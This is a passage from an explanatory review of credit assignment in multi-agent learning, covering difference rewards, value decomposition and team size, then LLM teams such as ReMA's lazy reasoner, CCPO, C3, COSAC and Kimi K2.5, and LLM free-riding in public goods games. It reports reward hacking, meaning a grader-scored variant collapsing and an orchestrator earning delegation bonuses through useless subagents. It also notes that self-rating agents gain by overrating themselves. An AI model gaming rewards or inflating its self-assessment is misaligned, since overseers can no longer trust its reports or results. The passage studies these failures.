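*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) showed that the same problem affects policy-gradient methods. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured it in a game where agents shared the penalty for overloading resources. The variance of each agent's learning signal rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. This increase is steeper than the formula predicts, perhaps because the number of resources grew too.

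A common reward can be hard to learn from even without random noise. Bagnell and Ng's *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* considers n agents that each have one right action and one wrong one. After each trial, the algorithm sees only what fraction of them chose correctly. That fraction has n + 1 possible values, while there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of right actions, so each trial gives little information. They proved that any algorithm needs at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1) trials in the worst case to come close to the best result. If the agents are 100,000 traffic lights, the minimum is about 2,800 trials. If the algorithm can also see each agent's own reward, the number of trials needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n.

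A reward signal can have low variance and still be of little use for learning. If a team receives a reward only when every agent picks the right one of two actions, random play succeeds once in four tries with two agents, but once in 1,024 with ten. With ten agents, almost every reward is zero, so the rewards vary little but give the agents little to learn from. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a simple example in which the variance falls as agents are added, while the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially.

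### Subtracting the part that others caused

One remedy is to subtract from an agent's reward a term that depends on its teammates but not on its own action. Suppose agents A and B can each work or idle. The team earns 0 if both idle, 1 if only one works and 8 if both work. Working is always better for the team, and effort is not penalized.

If B works half the time, A's average reward is 0.5 when it idles and 4.5 when it works, a gap of 4. But A's reward also depends on B. A gets 1 when only one of them works, whichever one it is. The table shows A's reward under three reward rules. The last column is the sum of the variances of A's reward when it idles and when it works.

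| Reward for agent A | Both idle | Only B works | Only A works | Both work | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Aristocrat utility | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

A's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if A had idled. If both work, A gets 8 − 1 = 7. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls this type of reward the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the actual result with what would have happened if the agent had never existed.

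Wolpert and Tumer introduced the aristocrat utility in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. It subtracts from the team's reward the average the team would have earned across A's possible actions, weighted by how often A takes each one. If A works half the time and B is working, the average is (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, so A gets 3.5 for working and −3.5 for idling.

Working gives A an average reward 4 higher than idling under all three rules, because the subtracted amount does not depend on A's choice. The number of trials A needs is therefore proportional to the total variance. A needs 72% as many trials with the difference reward as with the common reward, and 36% as many with the aristocrat utility.

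B's work raises the team reward by 1 when A idles and by 7 when A works. The aristocrat utility does better here because it subtracts the average effect, 4, for B's work, whereas the difference reward always subtracts 1. Some noise remains in both because the value of A's work depends on what B does. If the agents' contributions added up, either rule would remove all the noise that B causes.

Both rules assume that the designer can find out what the team would have earned if A had acted differently. A simulator that can replay a situation exactly makes this possible, though slow. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) notes that such replays are impossible in the strategy game StarCraft and in the real world. The aristocrat utility is harder to calculate because it requires a value for every action the agent could have taken, and the agent's own probabilities change as it learns.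 According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the wonderful life utility is easier to evaluate but gives a less clear signal.

### Estimating the counterfactual

The StarCraft researchers replaced the simulator with a learned estimate. Their method, COMA, trains a network called a critic to predict the team's reward from the situation and everyone's actions. To judge A's action, COMA keeps B's action fixed and uses the critic to estimate the value of each action A could have taken. It then subtracts the average of these values, weighted by A's current probabilities, from the value of the action A took. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic. In the example, if the critic is accurate, the result is exactly the aristocrat utility.

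COMA depends on the critic's estimates being accurate for situations that may rarely have occurred. If A and B have hardly ever worked together, the critic might still estimate the reward for this at 1 instead of 8. A would then get (1 − 1)/2 = 0 credit for working alongside B, when it should get 3.5. The networks in the wildfire experiment described earlier made similar errors in estimating individual contributions.

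None of these methods changes an agent's best reply. Suppose an agent working alone does damage, so the team earns −3, but the team still earns 8 when both agents work. If B idles, A's difference reward for working is −3, so idling is A's best reply. Better credit assignment would make both agents learn faster to stay in the bad equilibrium, where both idle.

### Dividing a value between the agents

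Value decomposition estimates the team's value as a sum, Q(A's action) + Q(B's action), and adjusts both networks whenever the sum differs from the reward. It needs neither a simulator nor a central critic. B's network can account for the part of the reward that B caused, so that part need not add noise to the training of A's network. After training, each agent acts on its own network, and if each picks the action with its highest Q-value, the sum is also as high as possible.

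This works perfectly if the agents' contributions add up. They do not in the example where a lone worker earns 1, and the sums that best fit the four rewards are −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Both agents still learn to work, but they undervalue working together by 1.5.

That error becomes harmful if the agents can choose an alternative. In a test reported in *QMIX* (2018), one agent first chose between a safe branch, where every pair of actions earned 7, and a risky branch with the same rewards as the example (0, 1, 1 and 8). Value decomposition learned a value of only 6.51 for the pair that earned 8. It therefore took the safe branch and earned 7, as did independent learners, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The independent learners valued the better action in the risky branch at about 4.5, its average reward with a partner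 acting at random.

QMIX earned 8 because it can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways than a sum. Another network combines them, and it can learn any combination that never falls when one agent's value rises. In the example, if each agent's value is 0 for idling and 1 for working, the formula Q(A) + Q(B) + 6 × Q(A) × Q(B) gives the four rewards exactly. Each agent can still choose its own best action, since raising its own value never lowers the team's.

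QMIX cannot represent the game in which a lone worker does damage, because A's work helps if B works and hurts if B idles. If both agents try working and idling equally often, QMIX's closest fit still ranks working first. But if each idles nine times out of ten, the closest fit ranks idling first, and both agents keep idling. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes later methods, including QTRAN and QPLEX, that can represent a wider range of team rewards.

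A designer can also leave irrelevant teammates out of an agent's learning signal. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) tested this by computing the signal with and without those teammates, using identical networks so that the networks could not cause any difference. The signal was less noisy without the irrelevant teammates.

### Why a small team can learn better than a large one

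So far, a teammate has mainly been a source of noise, but sharing rewards can also help an agent learn a supporting role. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, studied independent learners that split their rewards equally. If n teammates earn R₁ to Rₙ, each receives

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n.

Effort carries no private penalty, so this split reward favours the same behaviour as a common reward if the team includes everyone.

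The simplest example has two places, here called the switch and the orchard. An agent earns nothing at the switch, but visiting it makes a reward of r available at the orchard. Once the reward is collected, an agent must visit the switch again to make another available. A lone agent must learn to go to the switch for a later reward. An agent with a teammate can receive r/2 while still at the switch if the teammate is collecting the reward at that moment.

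Most of this benefit comes from the first few teammates. If each teammate collects r half of the time, an agent at the switch receives an average of 0.25r in a team of two, 0.375r in a team of four and 0.45r in a team of ten, and never more than 0.5r in a team of any size. By the noise calculation above, however, detecting a given effect takes three times as many trials in a team of four as in a pair, and nine times as many in a team of ten. An agent's own visit also matters less in a large team, because a teammate has probably visited the switch already.

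Radke and colleagues describe the drawback of large teams as information sparsity. An action carries information if knowing that the agent took it changes the rewards one would predict. Learning becomes infeasible when an agent's actions carry almost no information on average, or when the amount varies too little from one action to another. They argue that large teams reach this point because an average of many rewards hardly varies. For independent rewards with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n. (The paper's appendix has σ²/√n, but both approach zero.)

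Dividing by n reduces an agent's own effect and the noise from its teammates by the same factor. The ratio of effect to noise is therefore the same as under a common reward, and it falls as the team grows. The shrinking variance is not a problem in itself, since multiplying every reward by n would undo it.

### Results for teams of different sizes

Radke and colleagues first tested a version of the two-place game with two extra places where nothing happened. The agents used Q-learning and moved at random about a third of the time. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward, and a pair earned 66.5% of theirs, about as much as the random moves allowed. Larger teams did worse relative to what they could have achieved. Their agents visited the switch too often and the orchard too rarely, and learned similar values for all their actions.

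The researchers also used Cleanup, a game in which agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow back only if an agent cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing directly. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In the team of four, one cleaner worked on the top half of the river and the other on the bottom half. A team of six had three cleaners, and two of them worked on the same stretch, although two cleaners had been enough for the team of four.

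Part of the decline in Cleanup may have come from splitting the same orchard among six agents instead of four, since the map stayed the same size and the score was an average per agent. The two-place game is better evidence because Radke and colleagues compared each team with its own best possible score. Still, the duplicated cleaning by the team of six in Cleanup suggests that its agents had trouble learning distinct roles.

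In Neural MMO, a survival game, agents had to gather both food and water and were rewarded when the scarcer of the two increased. A lone agent never learned to gather both, so it received no reward. Teams of two to four did best, because some agents specialized in food and others in water, and they shared what they gathered. Agents in larger teams got in one another's way.

Sharing rewards with a single teammate also changed how agents treated outsiders. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents without teammates learned to defect. When each agent had one teammate, cooperation became common throughout the population, even though teammates met only 3% of the time. Agents in teams of 30 chose almost at random.

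These results show that rewarding every agent for the whole population's success can be worse than rewarding small groups, even when the designer cares about the whole population. They do not establish one best team size. Teams of two to four agents suited games that needed about two roles, and the researchers suspect that the best size in Neural MMO depends on the number of resources and tasks.

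### What later work changed

DeepMind's results from 2017 suggested that independent learners needed a special method to succeed with a team reward. But *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites two papers, from 2020 and 2022, in which a simpler approach matched the specialized methods on StarCraft tasks. The agents shared one network and learned from the team reward alone, using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Agents trained in a similar way to play hide-and-seek also developed a division of labour.

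Sharing a network probably helps because teammates immediately gain what one agent learns, so a weak agent does not stay weak while another improves. Each episode also gives the shared network one example per agent. If the agents all need the same skill, these extra examples can offset the extra noise. This advantage shrinks when agents need different skills, and Sunehag and colleagues had already seen a shared network perform poorly in Checkers.

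Noise remains a problem in some larger teams. Yang and Liu trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers of different types. With two agents, two versions of PPO performed about as well as the researchers' own method. With ten, both scored about −29, compared with −9.7 for the new method, although they had trained for two and a half times as long. (Scores closer to zero are better.)

Yang and Liu's method uses an engineering model to calculate how the load should be spread across the servers. Each agent then receives an extra signal showing whether its action moved the load towards that target. Only a few agents affect any one server, so the noise in this signal levels off as the team grows. With up to 1,500 agents, the method came close to its final performance within ten episodes on average. The comparison with PPO is uneven because PPO did not have the engineering model, but the result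 supports Bagnell and Ng's point that large teams benefit from information beyond the common reward.

Yang and Liu also write that noise still grows with team size under difference rewards, COMA and value decomposition. This is too broad for exact difference rewards, because when the team's reward is the sum of the agents' contributions, subtracting what the team would have earned without an agent removes all the noise from its teammates. Their criticism is stronger when the agents' contributions depend on one another, or when a network has to estimate each contribution from the shared reward.

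*Avalon-M1* applies the simpler approach to language models, training every agent on one collective signal without estimating individual credit.

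## Language models trained together on one reward

Teams of language models can also develop lazy agents, even when the agents share one network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, a system in which two agents solve mathematics problems by conversation. A planner breaks the problem down and checks progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. They take turns until the planner declares the work finished, then the reasoner gives the final answer. Both agents use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their instructions.

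ReMA trains with a version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same question. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, scaled by how much the rewards vary. If one of four attempts is correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Before scaling, the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three each have −0.25. ReMA applies an attempt's advantage to every turn in it, regardless of which role wrote the turn.

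The planner and the reasoner receive the same reward, with no penalty for effort, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. They also share a network, so the reasoner is unlikely to fall behind through lack of practice, as the idle agents in the maze did. But the planner can do the calculations itself, so the team can succeed without the reasoner.

In one example, the problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the two Ls but missed the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner ended the exchange, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. After the researchers fixed the training method, the planner asked the reasoner to count the letters, and the reasoner found both pairs.

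### Measuring influence by hiding a message

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a message mattered by hiding it from the model. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked all attention to one message and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. They quantified the difference using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose only two words could come next, and the model gives one of them a probability of 90% without the block. If the block lowers that to 30%, the divergence is about 0.79. If the block lowers it only to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002.

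Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had a substantial influence on what came next. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The researchers also tried telling the planner not to calculate the final answer and the reasoner not to leave its reply blank. This narrowed the gap, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

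Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. On MATH500, a test of 500 questions, the untrained pair scored 75.0%, the ReMA pair 74.4% and the pair with stricter instructions 75.6%, a range of only six questions.

However, a step's influence can differ from its usefulness. A wrong step can strongly affect the next message, while a correct check of the planner's arithmetic may barely affect it, because the model can read the same numbers in the planner's own message.

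### How averaging over turns rewarded silence

ReMA divides each exchange's update by its number of turns, so that long exchanges do not dominate training. Zhang and colleagues identify this division as a cause of the laziness. Suppose two correct exchanges start in the same way, but one ends after 2 turns and the other after 5. With an advantage of 0.75, each turn gets a weight of 0.375 in the short exchange and 0.15 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the choices that led to the short exchange 2.5 times as strongly as those that led to the long one, although both exchanges earned the same reward.

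During the first 20 training steps, exchanges in which one role left a blank or copied the other had fewer turns on average than the rest. Because these exchanges were shorter, blank replies could get extra reinforcement whenever the planner solved the problem anyway.

The paper also says that short exchanges are penalized less when they fail, but its formula implies the opposite. Dividing an advantage of −0.25 by the number of turns gives −0.125 per turn over 2 turns and −0.05 over 5. Earlier research on single models, which the paper cites, examined the same effect when dividing by the number of tokens, which favours short answers when they are correct and needlessly long ones when they are wrong.

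The direction of the bias therefore depends on how well an exchange is going. Suppose half of all attempts at a question succeed, but a good plan raises the chance to 90%. Stopping after 2 turns then has an average weight of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 per turn. If 3 more turns of discussion made success certain, the weight would be (1 − 0.5)/5 = 0.1, so training would favour stopping even though discussion would earn a higher reward. If a poor plan leaves a 20% chance of success whether or not discussion continues, the weights are −0.15 for 2 turns and −0.06 for 5, so training favours continuing. On this account, the reasoner learns to stay silent mainly when the planner has already done well.

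None of this gives the reasoner an incentive to shirk. In the example with the good plan, an agent that maximized its reward would keep the discussion going. The idleness is a failure of learning, because the training method pushes the model away from behaviour that would earn more reward.

### What the repair achieved

Zhang and colleagues call their repaired method Dr. MAMR, for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right". It no longer divides by the number of turns. Because that change alone did not cure the laziness, it also gives each message a small credit for its influence on the next one, averaged over messages with nearly the same meaning in other attempts. (The printed formula subtracts in an order that would reward messages the next one does not depend on, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

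The third change lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns credit if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The model rarely restarted on its own, so the researchers first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics tests for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

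| Model size (parameters) | One model trained alone | Two roles, untrained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70% | 30.63% | 42.62% | 48.07% |
| 7 billion | 55.08% | 50.24% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion | 58.05% | 55.41% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

ReMA training improved the pair at every model size, but a single model trained alone did better. Only the repaired version generally outperformed a single model, though at 14 billion parameters the single model did slightly better on two of the seven tests.

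Two of the tests are very small, but they count as much as the others in the average. AIME24 has 30 questions and AMC23 has 40, so one more correct answer on AIME24 adds 3.3 points to that score and almost half a point to the average. Without these two tests, the averages for the 7-billion-parameter models are 62.8% for the single model, 60.1% for ReMA and 65.3% for Dr. MAMR. The ranking stays the same, but Dr. MAMR's lead over the single model shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.5.

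The researchers also removed each change in turn from the 7-billion version.

| Version | AIME24, correct out of 30 | AMC23, correct out of 40 | Gaokao2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 6 | 25 | 65.20% | 52.34% |
| Still dividing by turns | 4 | 22 | 63.64% | 47.85% |
| No influence credit | 4 | 21 | 63.38% | 45.31% |
| No restarts | 5 | 23 | 63.90% | 50.58% |
| ReMA | 4 | 20 | 57.92% | 42.58% |

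On AIME24, the full method is only two questions ahead of ReMA, which could easily be chance. OlympiadBench is a larger test and separates the versions better. Removing the influence credit lowered the score there by 7.0 points, while restoring the division by number of turns lowered it by 4.5. The turn-count bias therefore seems to be only part of the problem.

Some bias may also remain in the repaired method, because it averages each turn's update over the tokens in that turn. When an exchange succeeds, the choice to stop at once gets the full weight of a blank reply, while the choice to start writing a 200-token reply gets only 1/200 of that turn's weight.

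The repair made training more stable. ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and collapsed after 20 with the 3-billion-parameter one, while Dr. MAMR kept improving. The researchers also tried scoring every turn of ReMA with a separate grading model, and training collapsed within about 30 steps. They attribute this collapse to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise the grader's score without doing the task better. But their formula adds the grader's score to the ratio between a message's new and old probabilities, not to its reward, so the test does not show that grading individual turns is a bad idea.

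### Removing an agent and comparing

Influence credit rewards a message for changing what comes next, whether or not the answer improves. Three methods from 2026 instead estimate how much a message changed the team's reward. Difference rewards and the aristocrat utility are based on the same idea.

The simplest is CCPO, from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is

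Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone).

If a correct answer earns 1, the Thinker gets 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0 for making no difference and −1 for turning a right answer into a wrong one. The method cannot remove the Solver, because there would be no answer without it, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the pair's reward and the reward it gets when working alone. The pair's reward has more weight if the Thinker has usually helped. Each attempt requires one extra run of the Solver and one extra check of an answer.

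The paper proves that this credit can be less noisy than a shared reward, but only compared with a shared reward from which nothing has been subtracted. GRPO already subtracts the average reward for the question. The Solver's solo answers do not depend on the Thinker's messages, so they cannot show which message on that question was better, but they can add noise. If the pair and the Solver alone each succeed half of the time, the shared reward has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between the pair's reward and the Solver's solo reward has a variance of 0.5.

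This may help to explain CCPO's mixed results against the shared reward. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons overall. But on AMC23, the 7-billion-parameter model got 23 of the 40 questions right with the shared reward and only 18 with CCPO. With a related training algorithm, GSPO, and two copies of the same model, CCPO was better in four comparisons, tied in three and worse in three, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. It was also better on three of five tests for a pair of different models. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation.

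The trained Solvers used the Thinker's reasoning. On MATH500, removing it lowered the score from 61.0% to 56.4% for the smallest model, but only from 77.6% to 76.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The same paper tests a method that needs less computation, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. Each agent starts with a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. A higher rating gives an agent slightly more credit when the answer is right and slightly more blame when it is wrong. The two adjustments are the same size, so an agent would gain by overrating itself whenever the team is right more than half the time. With GSPO, this method matched or beat the shared reward in eight of ten comparisons, but on AMC23 the smallest model scored 35.0% with it and 42.5% with the shared reward.

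### Running the team again from the same point

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, compare a message with others that the same agent could have written. Their method, C3, returns to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. If alternative j leads to an average reward of Q(j), its credit is

A(j) = Q(j) − the average Q of the other alternatives.

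Suppose a planner writes two plans, and the team continues from each plan four times. If the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one, the first plan's credit is 0.5 and the second's is −0.5.

This avoids giving later agents a prompt they would not normally see, as happens when an agent is removed altogether. Chen and colleagues point out that CCPO's comparison measures the value of having the agent there at all. The comparison shifts the credit of every alternative message by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but can distort comparisons between agents. In cases where the choice of message mattered and influenced later answers, the shift averaged only 0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20.

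C3's credit is correct on average if the record of the conversation contains everything that later agents will use. This condition is easy to meet when agents only exchange text, but it fails if an agent has changed a website or database that the researcher cannot restore.

Re-running can take less computation than it sounds because the team does not repeat the earlier work. For two agents, Chen and colleagues used two plans with four solutions each, which required 10 messages instead of the 16 needed for eight separate runs. In one experiment, C3 used 120 million tokens in training, compared with 192 million for a method that trained a critic.

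The estimates were also fairly accurate. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of alternatives correlated at 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 new continuations. Two such 16-continuation rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29.

Adding agents does not in itself make a credit noisier. If a designer samples a total of B continuations across n alternatives, and rewards after a given message have variance σ², each credit has variance σ²n²/(B(n − 1)). With two alternatives and eight continuations, that is σ²/2, whatever the team's size. But the total number of continuations grows with the number of messages to be credited.

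The differences that C3 is designed to measure can also become very small in a long chain. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten. The first of the ten agents only restated the problem, so its choice of words hardly affected the final answer. Their estimates of signal and noise imply that ranking those messages as reliably as in the two-agent chain would take roughly 100 continuations of each message per half instead of 2. The extra continuations would help little, because even accurate credit gives an agent almost no reason to write better messages when later agents make up for bad ones.

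C3's clearest success was on MATH500 with outputs limited to 512 tokens. Over five training runs, teams averaged 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with a shared reward and 69.3% with a critic. C3's lead over the shared reward was not statistically significant on the other three tests, and both scored 93.4% on one of them.

C3's lead over the shared reward was much smaller when outputs could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The untrained team already scored 88.5% on MATH500, and training raised this to 89.0% with the shared reward and 89.5% with C3. On Minerva, another test, the shared-reward team scored 60.0% and the C3 team 59.8%. Much of the earlier gap may therefore reflect how well each team learned to work within a tight limit. These figures come from one run per method, and the shared-reward scores come from a version saved partway through training. By the end of training, the shared-reward team's answers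 had grown to the maximum length, and it scored 1.9% on MATH500.

### Predicting the reward instead of checking it

Running a team again is expensive if checking the result is expensive, as when a robot has to carry out a plan. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid extra checks by fitting a model of the reward. COSAC first collects a batch of ordinary team runs and uses regression to estimate how much each agent's action adds to the reward:

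predicted reward = φ₁(first agent's action) + … + φₖ(last agent's action).

It then lets the later agents continue from each action without checking the results. An agent's credit is the average predicted reward given its action, minus the average predicted reward just before it acted.

Suppose a planner chooses plans X and Y equally often, and a programmer then works carefully or quickly. The regression gives X a value of 0.1, Y 0.2, careful work 0.6 and quick work 0.2. The programmer works carefully 75% of the time after X and 25% after Y. The predicted reward is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for X and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for Y, and the average is 0.55. X gets a credit of 0.05 because it leads the programmer to work carefully more often, even though Y has the higher value by itself.

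COSAC still has to generate the continuations. This tradeoff is worthwhile when checking rewards takes a lot of resources, but less so when a short program can check the language models' answers, because generating the text then takes most of the compute.

Like value decomposition, an additive model misses rewards that depend on a combination of actions. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a game that rewarded two agents only when their choices matched in a certain way. Average regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible play, was 0.144 for the additive version and 0.104 for the shared reward. Adding a term for each pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of agents and actions.

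In a simpler game where each agent picked one of four actions in turn, the shared reward was best for teams of two, with a regret of 0.116 compared with COSAC's 0.125. The two methods were almost equal with four agents. With ten, COSAC had the lower regret, at 0.102 compared with 0.125 for the shared reward. This matches the earlier calculation that teammates' noise matters more as a team grows.

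The researchers then trained four small language models to answer science questions in turn. To use the regression, they grouped each agent's output by the answer it chose. When the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the right answer, their final average reward was 0.910 under COSAC and 0.838 under the shared reward. When the reward depended only on individual correctness, the average was slightly higher under the shared reward, at 0.922 versus 0.903, but the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment used only ten questions, and the scores measure how quickly the teams learned those questions, not how well they would answer new ones.

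The paper's last experiment used a team of four programming agents: a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer. Over the whole of training, the team lost 61% less reward with COSAC than with the shared reward. But one of the ten tasks produced 81% of the improvement, and without that task the reduction was 24%. COSAC did better than the shared reward on four tasks, tied on two and did worse on four.

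The overall difference in learning speed was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs. COSAC also used four times its default learning rate to make up for its smaller credits.

In these experiments, C3 learned more slowly than the shared reward in the four-action game at every team size, and it had the lowest average reward of the four methods on the science questions. Every method could check the same number of rewards in the game, but C3 used many of its checks on re-runs, so it made fewer updates. Chen and colleagues had used the same eight final answers to credit both of their agents, so C3 needed no more checks there than eight ordinary runs. The ranking of C3 and the shared reward therefore depends on team size and on which resource the researcher holds fixed.

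### How developers train agent teams

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed 84 papers, benchmarks and products up to May 2026. Ten used a plain shared reward, and 15 combined team and individual rewards using weights set by hand. Zhang chose the entries by hand, so they may not be typical.

The clearest public example from industry is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An orchestrator divides a task among as many as 100 subagents, and creating a subagent is one of the actions it learns to take. According to Zhang, its reward is

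r = r(task) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish).

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards finishing faster than one agent working step by step, and the third rewards subagents for completing their work. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. The bonuses help at the start, when an orchestrator that never delegates cannot discover that delegating is useful. If the bonuses stayed, the orchestrator could earn them by creating subagents that do nothing of value, which Zhang calls pseudo-parallelism.

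A developer can also avoid lazy subagents by keeping them fixed and training only the orchestrator. The subagents then cannot learn to be idle, and any lasting change in the team's reward comes from the orchestrator. The drawback is that the subagents also cannot learn to work better with the orchestrator. Zhang's description shows that Moonshot trained the orchestrator, but not whether Moonshot kept the subagents fixed.

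Less is public about other leading developers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no disclosure of whether either company trains its agents to coordinate. Anthropic has described how sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler over about 2,000 sessions, but the description doesn't cover how the company rewarded them in training.

Commercial teams can also be much larger than the ones in the experiments. Most academic systems that Zhang reviewed take 10 to 100 steps per task, while Moonshot reports up to 1,500 for Kimi K2.5 and 4,000 for its successor, K2.6. If every step added independent noise as large as the effect of one good decision, then by the earlier formula, detecting that effect would take 8 trials with 2 steps and about 12,000 with 1,500. A shared reward may therefore be harder to learn from at that scale than results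 from teams of two to four models suggest.

Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop. ReMA's training affected that decision anyway by averaging over turns.

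## Language models placed in groups without joint training

Joint training can teach one language model in a team to stay silent. But many teams consist of models whose weights no longer change. If such a model does less in a group than it would alone, the cause must be its earlier training or its prompt.

Researchers have called these models free-riders, bystanders and loafers, but these terms cover three different behaviours. A model can choose a low contribution in a game that its prompt describes. It can defer to its peers, giving their answer instead of its own. Or it can use less computation on a task because others are also working on it. Only the third is low effort in the sense used so far, since answering "20" in a game takes no more computation than answering "0".

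### Low contributions in a described game

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and joined one of two groups before contributing. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In one group, members could then spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. Members of the other group could do neither. Agents saw anonymous records of up to five earlier rounds, and the prompt did not specify a goal.

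If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by holding back all 20 of its tokens. When sanctions are allowed, it loses 18 tokens if each of the other six spends one token to punish it.

The first four models in the table are ordinary language models, and the rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earnings include a 20-token allowance for sanctions, so each agent earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything.

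| Model | Mean contribution | Contributions of 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions | Mean earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
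| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 on average. They mostly used sanctions to punish, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments.

The ordinary models all contributed more than the reasoning models, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. In one explanation, o1-mini correctly wrote that free-riding was the best way to maximize its own gain without sanctions. Llama wrote that contributing would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong about the direct return, but Llama also predicted that a large contribution would attract rewards, which could make contributing worthwhile. GPT-4o sorted the explanations and found appeals to cooperation 63 percentage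 points more often among models whose cooperation grew than among those whose cooperation collapsed.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation, but the evidence in their table is less clear. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI. One of them, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, although the highest setting had only one run. High contributions did not guarantee high earnings. At its highest setting, o3-mini earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. Without punishments it would have earned about 47.5, a difference equivalent to about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round.

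The researchers also changed the payoffs and rewrote the prompt as a story for Llama and o1-mini, and both models behaved largely as before.

### Newer models and a stated goal

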